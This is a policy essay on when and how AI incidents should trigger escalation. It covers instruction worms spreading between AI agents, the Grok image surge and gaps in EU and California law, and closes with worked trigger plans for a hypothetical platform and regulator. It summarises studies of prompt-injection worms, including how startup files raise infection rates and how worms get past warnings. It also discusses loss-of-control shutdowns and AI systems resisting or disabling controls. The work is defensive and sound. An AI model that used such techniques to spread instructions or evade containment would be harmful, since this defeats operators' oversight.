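The researchers then worked through ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at each point. They escalated five incidents, gave two a lower-level alert and discarded three. One alert concerned Moltbook, where security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database containing about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had resulted, so the incident met only the near-miss criterion.

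The Grok images were among the incidents that the researchers escalated as a group, because a single image might rate only level 2 or 3, below the threshold of level 4. Even as a group, the images did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm on the numerical severity scale. They scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for adding these scores together. The researchers therefore relied on their own judgement that millions of such images amounted to severe harm when they escalated them.

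### Four faults in the existing rules

Gomez and colleagues conclude that current laws will miss many incidents because of four design faults. The most serious one for a fast-growing harm is that companies usually have to wait for confirmed harm. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but not what the thieves do afterwards. Gomez and colleagues would allow escalation before harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. A confirmed agent worm could easily meet all three conditions. Of the triggers they examined in the two laws, only SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developer to get around controls clearly works without confirmed harm.

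The second fault is judging incidents one at a time. The AI Act mentions risks that spread "at scale across the value chain" but has no procedure for recognising a pattern, and SB 53 refers to "a single incident". A company could therefore receive 10,000 similar complaints and correctly conclude that none is reportable.

A third fault is that some thresholds are impossible to test quickly. To decide whether an incident infringes fundamental rights, a developer would have to identify every relevant obligation and work out what a breach would look like in its own data. SB 53 sets clear thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but these are too high to cover a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommend agreeing in advance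 on measurable substitutes for legal terms, and walking staff through realistic incidents to find which terms need them.

The fourth fault is that the laws are written for incidents with a beginning and an end, not for ongoing conditions such as psychological harm from chatbots. Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger based on an abnormal change in the rate of such harm. To use one, companies would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and set limits. The trigger could fire if the rate jumped above its baseline or kept rising for a set period. A trigger based on a sustained rise would resemble the worm detectors that flagged steady growth instead of a high count.

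However, a rate trigger needs a reliable baseline, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that recorded AI incidents are too few to provide one. Most of the useful data belongs to private developers, who would therefore choose their own baselines. A new product has no history from which to calculate one. Grok's image-editing tool had been in use for only a few days when the surge began, so xAI would have had to use a baseline from its older image features.

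The researchers considered making speed of spread a separate criterion in the framework, but included it in the sixth because they thought it affected only how urgent an incident was, not whether to escalate it. When growth is exponential, however, speed also affects whether to escalate. An incident with 100 cases may need no outside help if cases double every month, but could need help from several countries the same day if they double every six hours.

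The test is also small. The researchers chose the incidents, designed the criteria and applied them, and they note that other assessors might have classified the incidents differently. Their criticism of the laws is better supported than their own framework, because most of that criticism follows directly from the wording of the rules.

### What health and financial rules offer

The rule for immediate escalation comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. The regulations list diseases that countries must report from the first case, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. For other urgent events, a country has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if it may be an international emergency. Listing a disease in advance saves up to 48 hours of assessment, during which a harm that doubles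 every six hours would double eight times. An equivalent list for AI could include any confirmed case of software that uses an AI model to copy itself to new machines.

Notification has not guaranteed quick action. The Ebola outbreak in Guinea became known internationally in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. When the WHO's emergency committee met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020, it was divided over whether to declare an emergency, and the WHO declared one a week later. Confirmed cases worldwide rose from 581 to 7,818 in that week, though part of the increase came from wider testing. The regulations specify when a country must report, but they leave the declaration of an emergency to judgement and set no case count that requires it.

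Countries also have reasons not to report outbreaks. South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and within days other governments banned flights from the region. An AI company that reports early may likewise lose customers while a competitor with the same problem says nothing. The Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of guilt reduces the legal risk but not the risk of losing customers.

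DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires banks and other financial firms to add together incidents that share a root cause. Its thresholds are easier to measure than those in the AI Act. They include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a cost of more than €100,000.

DORA's timetable would be too slow for a harm that copies itself. Firms have to check for recurring incidents only once a month, and a harm with a six-hour doubling time could double 120 times between checks. An AI provider could still add up related cases, but have software do it every hour. Grouping cases across companies is harder. An instruction worm might produce 20 reports at each of five providers, and none of them would see enough to act, even if the 100 reports together would clearly show an outbreak.

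### Who may order a shutdown

A regulator that receives a report in time may still lack the power or the plan to act on it. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers define and regularly practise how an alarm moves up through the organisation, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. This is another reason to act on early signs rather than wait for damage.

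EU law gives the Commission some of the necessary powers. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, but doesn't have to. The Article is better suited to a dangerous model than to a spreading incident, because the request goes to the model's provider. It would help little against a worm that runs on copies of an open-weight model, or against a marketplace that distributes infected add-ons.

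The Omnibus reduces the number of authorities involved. Orrick notes that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms. The AI Office also receives the serious incident reports for these systems. One office could therefore see related incidents that would otherwise be reported to separate national authorities.

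AI could fit into China's existing general emergency system. The country's emergency law divides a response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, and Chinese guidelines for generative AI updated in September 2025 use the same phases with four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues propose adding if-then commitments to the first two phases, with regulators requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities. For the rescue phase, they suggest cutting off access to the model or the computing hardware. They concentrate on prevention and don't specify a number at which a suspension should begin. Chinese regulators have acted quickly without such a number, restricting the use of OpenClaw in government agencies and state-owned companies over data security concerns after it became popular in early 2026.

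*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that the right kind of authority depends on the cause of the loss of control. If the cause is accidental, such as several AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow, automatic circuit breakers should disconnect the systems. This ends the problem, and operators can restore service quickly. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, it may adapt to each measure, so officials should escalate step by step, with a higher authority approving each step, and keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

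Gruetzemacher matches these responses to three classes of severity. The mildest class includes measures within a single data centre, such as isolating a system. The next allows authorities to disconnect parts of the network or shut down groups of data centres. The most severe extends shutdowns to electricity and industrial production. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for this class because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

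An agent worm has features of both categories. A person may have written it, but it spreads automatically, and a worm that runs its own model can change tactics when an attempt fails. Defenders may need hours to find out which kind of incident they face, so it makes sense to start with a limited automatic measure in either case and decide afterwards whether to escalate. The two approaches differ more in how they end than in how they start. A circuit breaker is built for a quick restart, which would be risky against a worm. Gruetzemacher recommends that systems first return in a restricted "safe mode" while staff look for remaining threats.

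### Speed against error and abuse

The amount of proof an authority needs determines how quickly it can act. A strict law might let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Involving a court can help prevent abuse of emergency powers. Millions of people and businesses may depend on a model, and an official who can switch it off at will could punish a company for criticising the government or favour its competitors. The danger is greater where the government has other interests in the technology. Zhang and colleagues cite research that describes the Chinese state as a regulator, investor and customer of AI companies, and another analysis that finds its main concern is controlling information. A government in that position could use an emergency power meant for worms to shut down a chatbot because of what it tells users.

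Such a strict standard is hard to meet while an exponential harm is still small and easiest to stop. A government with 31 reports of a worm would have to convince a judge that the worm would soon cause a catastrophe, using a doubling time estimated from a few hours of data. By the time the damage was obvious, an order against one provider might no longer contain the worm. The standard would also rule out orders to stop many serious harms. A court might well not call the Grok images catastrophic, for example, even though they affected a huge number of people.

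Courts can act quickly, but a computer worm can spread faster. When Austin restricted restaurants at the end of 2020, three courts dealt with the dispute in three days. In that time, a harm that doubles every six hours would grow about 4,000-fold. Even if a court held a hearing within 24 hours, the harm could grow 16-fold first.

Automatic action also has dangers. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems by default if someone tampers with the breaker. This stops an AI system from disabling its own off switch, but it also lets an attacker cause a shutdown by tampering. A breaker that can disconnect a national network would therefore be a tempting target.

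A court could review an emergency order after it takes effect instead of before. For example, the law could let a regulator suspend a specific function for 24 hours on evidence defined in advance, and require a judge's approval for any extension. A mistaken or malicious order would then block the function for at most a day, provided the law also barred the regulator from issuing a new order when the first expired. A day is also long enough to collect better evidence. If the suspension failed, a harm that doubles every six hours would double four times in that day. Blocking a whole model would affect far more people, so the case for requiring a judge's approval first is much stronger.

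## A worked trigger plan for a deployer and a regulator

A trigger plan has to suit the speed of the harm and the powers of whoever carries it out. The table compares the outbreaks and market halts on both. Company commitments and legal deadlines are rules rather than incidents, so they have no doubling time.

| Case | Doubling time | Actual reaction time | Who could see the spread | Who could stop it | What stopping cost |
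|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | up to an hour | network monitors | network operators, but not in time | very little, because few critical services used the port |
| COVID-19 in Austin, December 2020 | about 25 days | two days after the threshold | hospitals, health department | residents, city and state | closed businesses, cancelled gatherings |
| US market halts, March 2020 | no steady doubling | seconds for shares, a minute for futures | exchanges | exchanges | 15 minutes without trading each time |
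| Toronto laboratory worm | roughly 30 hours | no response tested | owner of the network | owner of the network | isolated machines |
| AgentWorm (projection) | 0.43–0.66 contact cycles | no response tested | agent platforms, model providers | agent platforms, model providers | fewer contacts, some lost functions |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | about 8.5 hours | at least 28 hours after GitHub's notification | npm, security companies | npm | removed packages, blocked uploads |
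| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | about 3.3 hours | about 7 hours to the first known removals | npm, security companies | npm, some package owners | removed packages |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | a jump | 8 days to the first restriction | xAI, X and the public | xAI and X | a popular free feature |

Only Austin responded to a real outbreak within one doubling. Roughly two doublings passed before the first known removals in November 2025, and at least three passed between GitHub's notification and the end of the September wave. Stopping these outbreaks took fairly little effort, so the operator could have acted on weaker evidence than it did.

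### An invented platform and its indicators

The platform in this plan is hypothetical, and so are its costs, detection rates and reaction times. A real operator would replace these figures with its own measurements.

The operator hosts 100,000 AI agents that belong to thousands of customers and can message each other. The main threat is an instruction worm whose infections double every six hours. That speed would match the projections in *AgentWorm* if each agent met five new peers every 9 to 14 hours. The operator wants no more than 5,000 infected agents. Its main containment measure is disconnecting different customers' agents from each other, which it aims to do before infections pass 1,000. The gap between 1,000 and 5,000 leaves time for a full shutdown if disconnection fails.

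Disconnection takes up to six hours: one for the data to arrive, four for staff to examine a sample and one for the measure to take effect. The operator plans for a doubling time of three hours, half its best estimate, so infections could quadruple before the measure works. Under the threshold formula, the trigger must therefore fire before true cases exceed 250.

The first indicator is the number of unrelated accounts whose agents send the same new instruction. If software detects 40% of infected agents this way, it will count about 100 when 250 are infected. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed persuasive messages along chains of agents, and many messages lost their original content as each agent reworded them. The versions that kept their content across many agents usually told each agent to copy the text exactly. Matching text should therefore catch a worm that carries a precise harmful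 command. It could miss a worm whose wording drifts, and in some chains the reworded messages spread as well as the originals.

The second indicator is the estimated growth rate, which the software recalculates every hour from the number of accounts that began sending the instruction after receiving it. This helps distinguish a worm from an update that a customer gives to 500 agents, because the update causes one jump and then no further growth. Counting accounts instead of agents means each customer counts only once, which prevents the kind of false alarm that Duque and colleagues feared from a single nursing home.

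User reports are the third indicator. If users report 2% of cases, 250 infections produce five reports. A platform that already receives 20 complaints a day about strange behaviour wouldn't notice five more. Reports therefore work better as confirmation, when several customers describe the same behaviour. They may also reveal a reworded worm that text matching has missed.

### From blocking users to shutting down

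O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list the ways a developer can restrict an AI model after release. They divide them into five groups:

- **User restrictions** block particular users, or keep access open only for an approved list.
- **Frequency limits** cap the number of prompts, outgoing calls, users or applications.
- **Capability restrictions** include filtering outputs, shortening the model's working memory and limiting how far it can act by itself.
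- **Use restrictions** ban high-stakes applications or cut off tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown** ranges from withdrawing the model to cutting its power or destroying it.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for severe measures. Companies were slow to turn such advice into detailed plans. Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked clear, actionable plans for incidents after release.

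In a worm outbreak, the invented platform first holds the suspicious messages and leaves the accounts open, because most of them belong to victims. Against a planted campaign, blocking users would be the obvious first step. The platform also keeps a permanent warning about self-spreading instructions in every agent's standing instructions, since the warning takes little effort to add and there is no reason to wait for an outbreak. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, such a warning protected agents even from messages designed to overcome it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the instructions. AgentWorm got past its warnings more often, so the platform needs other defences too.

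The next step is a throttle that limits each agent to one new contact in the time it would normally make five, allows connections only to approved websites, and locks the startup file that agents read each time they wake. The website restriction matters because OpenClaw lets agents fetch pages from any public site by default, according to *Share-Borne AI Virus*. The file lock should also slow a worm considerably. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with the worm's instructions in their startup file infected the next agent in 55% of encounters, compared with 17% for agents that had saved them elsewhere.

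If the lock reduces AgentWorm's success rate in the same proportion, the lock and the contact limit together would stretch a six-hour doubling time to about two days for the most vulnerable model tested and four days for the least vulnerable. This is a rough estimate because it combines experiments on different worms and models. Each infected agent would still infect more than two others before an operator cleaned it, so the throttle would slow the outbreak but not end it.

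### What a false alarm costs

Suppose monitoring suggests that 100 agents are infected, each case costs $1,000, and staff need 12 hours to confirm whether the outbreak is real. If it is, cases double twice in that time, so waiting adds 300 cases, or $300,000 of harm. A throttle that costs $15,000 in lost business is worth using if the chance of a real outbreak is at least 5%, because 5% of $300,000 is $15,000. A shutdown that costs $150,000 is worth using only if the chance is at least 50%.

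For any action, the minimum probability is

C / (N × v × (2^(w/D) − 1))

where C is the cost of the action, N the number of cases now, v the cost of each case, w the wait for certainty and D the doubling time.

The calculation assumes that either action stops growth at once, that staff know the truth after 12 hours and can then stop the outbreak immediately, and that the operator pays for the action whether or not the alarm is real. Changing only the doubling time has a large effect:

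| Doubling time | Harm added by waiting 12 hours | Throttle worthwhile from | Shutdown worthwhile from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $1.5 million | 1% | 10% |
| 6 hours | $300,000 | 5% | 50% |
| 12 hours | $100,000 | 15% | never |

The 50% figure compares a shutdown with doing nothing. If a throttle has already stretched the doubling time to two days, 100 cases become only 119 in the next 12 hours. A shutdown would then prevent at most 19 cases, worth $19,000, and would not justify its cost even if the outbreak were certain. The operator should therefore shut down because milder measures have failed, not merely because it is more confident that the worm is real.

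The number of checks matters as much as the cost of each action. If the platform's software makes 10,000 checks a day and 0.1% of them give a false alarm, staff receive ten false alarms a day. If a real outbreak occurs once a month and the software always catches it, only about one alarm in 300 is real. Throttling the platform after every alarm would cost $150,000 a day.

GitHub faces this problem on npm, which receives more than 30,000 packages a day. A person confirms each malware detection before GitHub acts, because even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. O'Brien and colleagues add that people who see too many false alarms start to assume the next one is false too.

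Even so, a single alarm can justify a very cheap response. If three accounts send the same instruction and the outbreak is real, there are probably seven or eight true cases, and waiting 12 hours would add about $22,500 of harm. The chance that the outbreak is real is one in 300, so it is worth spending at most about $75 to prevent that harm. Holding a few messages for an hour may cost that little.

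A throttle needs a second indicator. If only 1% of the false alarms also show steady growth, the platform gets three combined false alarms a month for each real outbreak, and the chance that a combined alarm is real rises to 25%. At that probability, a $15,000 throttle is worthwhile once there are 20 true cases, which corresponds to eight observed accounts. The 25% estimate assumes that the two indicators produce false alarms independently. A popular new add-on could produce both identical text and steady growth, so the operator should check the estimate against its own record of alarms.

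### Four stages and who starts them

These calculations lead to the following plan:

| Stage | Trigger | Action | Who starts it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold | three unrelated accounts send the same new instruction | hold messages that contain it | software | after one hour, unless an engineer extends it |
| 2. Throttle | eight accounts, with an estimated doubling time under 24 hours | limit contacts and websites, lock startup files | software or any engineer on call | after 12 hours, unless the security lead on duty confirms the outbreak |
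| 3. Disconnect | 100 accounts, or a captured sample that copies itself in a test | stop messages between different customers' agents | security lead on duty, without asking | after repair and a two-day watch |
| 4. Shut down | new infections still rising three hours after disconnection | stop all agents except approved safety-critical ones | security lead on duty, if no executive answers within 15 minutes | in steps, with the security chief's approval |

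The gap between the second and third stages gives the throttle time to work. Going from eight accounts to 100 takes 3.6 doublings, or about 11 hours at a doubling time of three hours. If disconnection later fails completely, infections will reach about 3,200 before a shutdown takes effect, which is below the limit of 5,000. This estimate allows three hours to see that growth is continuing, one hour for the data to arrive and one hour for the shutdown itself.

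The plan gives the security lead authority to act alone because outbreaks often start when executives are unavailable. The first Shai-Hulud wave began on a Sunday, and the Grok images surged on New Year's Eve. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a model hijacks other users' requests at 1 a.m. An automatic rule suspends access for most customers once users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. staff have concluded that someone has broken in, and the head of security shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull to pause production, as an example of sharing the authority to stop work.

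Safety-critical customers who are exempt from an automatic suspension can still be harmed. In the same scenario, approved customers kept their access and continued to receive corrupted responses. The invented platform should therefore keep its exempt agents disconnected from all other agents, exempt or not. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend contracts that allow emergency restrictions and require critical customers to maintain a backup, such as an older model or human staff. Without such terms, the duty lead could hesitate to restrict access for fear of a lawsuit.

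Automatic measures expire because false alarms will set off most of them. Disconnection has no time limit, since an infected agent would resume spreading the worm once reconnected. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends a watch period after each stage of repair, because an AI system's output varies and one successful test can't prove that a fix works. The plan's two-day watch period is also long enough for agents to reread notes they check daily.

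A minimum duration prevents rapid switching between stages. Yang and colleagues required each stage in their Austin simulations to last at least 14 days, roughly half the time admissions took to double that December. A 14-day minimum would make little sense for a worm that doubles every six hours, since even a two-day watch covers eight doublings.

Microsoft also advises organisations to have at least one containment action they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, and to rehearse an AI-specific scenario at least once a year. One rehearsal a year is too few for this platform because its staff, software and customers change constantly. It should rehearse every three months, including once without warning at a weekend.

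In each exercise, staff plant a harmless marked instruction in 50 test agents and time every step until disconnection. They also measure the reporting fraction, which is the share of those agents that text matching finds. If it finds only ten of the 50, the fraction is 20% instead of 40%, and the threshold for disconnection must fall from 100 accounts to 50. If disconnection takes nine hours instead of six, the threshold must halve again.

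### The regulator's plan

A company that calculates only its own losses will act too late. If the platform bears $200 of the $1,000 that each infection costs, waiting 12 hours when there are 100 cases costs it only $60,000. It would throttle only if the chance of a real outbreak were at least 25%, and it would never choose a $150,000 shutdown. The regulator should therefore set the cost per case that companies use, including the harm to people who aren't their customers.

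The regulator's first trigger is a growth notice, which a platform must send within an hour of its second stage firing, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. The notice contains the count, the estimated doubling time and a sample of the instruction. Current legal deadlines run from 24 hours to 15 days. By the estimate above, three quarters of the notices would be false alarms. Eight such platforms would send about 24 false notices a month, roughly one per working day, which a small duty team could handle.

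Companies would also send the regulator hourly counts of recurring instructions, identified by digital fingerprints so that they don't have to share customers' messages. Suppose a worm spreads evenly across eight platforms, and each platform waits until it sees eight affected accounts. The regulator's combined count would reach eight when each platform has only one, which is three doublings earlier, or 18 hours for a worm that doubles every six hours. Doubling the combined threshold to 16 to limit false alarms would still save 12 hours. But fingerprints match only identical text, so companies would also need to send samples to catch a reworded worm.

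The regulator then has to warn other companies within minutes. NCSC NZ, New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, published an alert about the first Shai-Hulud wave on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after the first infected package appeared. The invented regulator automatically sends each confirmed sample to every platform so the platforms can start holding messages that contain it.

The strongest measure is an order that suspends messages between different customers' agents for 24 hours. The regulator and each platform draft it in advance, and any extension needs a judge's approval. The regulator may issue it if the pooled count has doubled twice within a day, two companies have confirmed the same sample, and the platform has not disconnected its customers within an hour of a request. Requiring two companies to confirm the sample makes it harder for an attacker or a competitor to provoke an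 order. Drafting the order in advance lets lawyers settle which services to exempt before an outbreak, rather than argue about it while infections spread.

### A worm as fast as Slammer

Both plans would fail at a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, because a worm would spread from one agent to 5,000 in less than two minutes. The platform's hourly count would arrive after the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable agent, and the regulator's notice would be useful only for cleaning up. Having few targets offers little protection. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines scattered across the whole internet in under an hour, and agents on one platform are much easier to find.

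Only a permanent limit on new contacts would help. If no agent could contact more than one new peer an hour, infections could at most double every hour, and reaching 5,000 would take at least 12 hours. Agents on this platform normally make about one new contact every two or three hours, so the limit would rarely affect legitimate customers. The platform must enforce the limit in the network, because a worm that took over the agent software could ignore any limit set there.

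The plan would still need a rule that the software disconnects customers without waiting for staff if the measured doubling time falls below three hours. At a doubling time of one hour, a six-hour reaction time would require disconnecting customers at about six observed accounts, before even the throttle had started. Automatic disconnection cuts the reaction time to two hours, so the original threshold of 100 accounts is low enough again.

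### A slow worm on home devices

The deployer's plan also fails against a worm that runs its own model on televisions and other household devices, because none of its activity passes through the platform. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* recommends dividing networks into small segments so that an infected machine can reach few others, but most households have one network for all their devices.

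The regulator has more time. If infections double every three days, as Anthropic's researchers expect, the worm will take about 40 days to spread from 100 devices to a million. But hourly counts would rise by only about 1% an hour, which is hard to distinguish from noise, so the regulator also needs a growth estimate based on daily or weekly counts.

Counting infections may still be too slow. Suppose the regulator wants to keep infections below 100,000, manufacturers need two weeks to distribute a repair, and only one infected device in 1,000 is detected. The trigger must then fire when about 3,900 devices are infected, of which only about four would have been detected. A single confirmed sample is therefore a better trigger than a count.

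The prepared order doesn't help either, because it applies to agent platforms. The regulator would need separate agreements with internet providers, model-hosting websites and manufacturers. Some manufacturers will be abroad or out of business, and their devices may never be repaired. There may be little time to reach these agreements, because Anthropic has warned that such worms could be only months away (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*).

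### A wave of image abuse

If the platform also offered an image tool, a surge like the one on Grok would not trigger two of its three indicators. Few instructions would match exactly because users word their requests differently, and a sudden jump followed by a steady volume doesn't look like exponential growth. The third indicator, user reports, would rise only after the images had reached their victims.

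The false-alarm calculation still works if the hourly volume replaces the doubling time. At Grok's rate of about 8,300 sexualised images of women an hour, waiting 12 hours adds roughly 100,000 images. Even if the operator valued the harm from each image at only $10, far less than most victims would, the delay would cause about $1 million in harm. Shutting down the image tool at a cost of $150,000 would then be worthwhile if there were at least a 15% chance that the surge was real.

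The platform should therefore add a separate trigger for images, based on the share that an automatic classifier flags in an hourly random sample. When the trigger fires, the software stops all edits of photos of real people. The platform should keep the exact threshold confidential because of the magnet effect, but share it with the regulator. It would be better still if the software always refused to undress people in photos.

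Pooling data adds little when one company already sees every request. The prepared order suits this case well if the regulator drafts a version for image tools, because one company can switch off the function for everybody. Issuing it should require only the classifier's results and an hour without action by the company, since there is no worm sample for a second company to confirm. The order would not remove images that users had already saved or stop people from making more with a model on their own computers.
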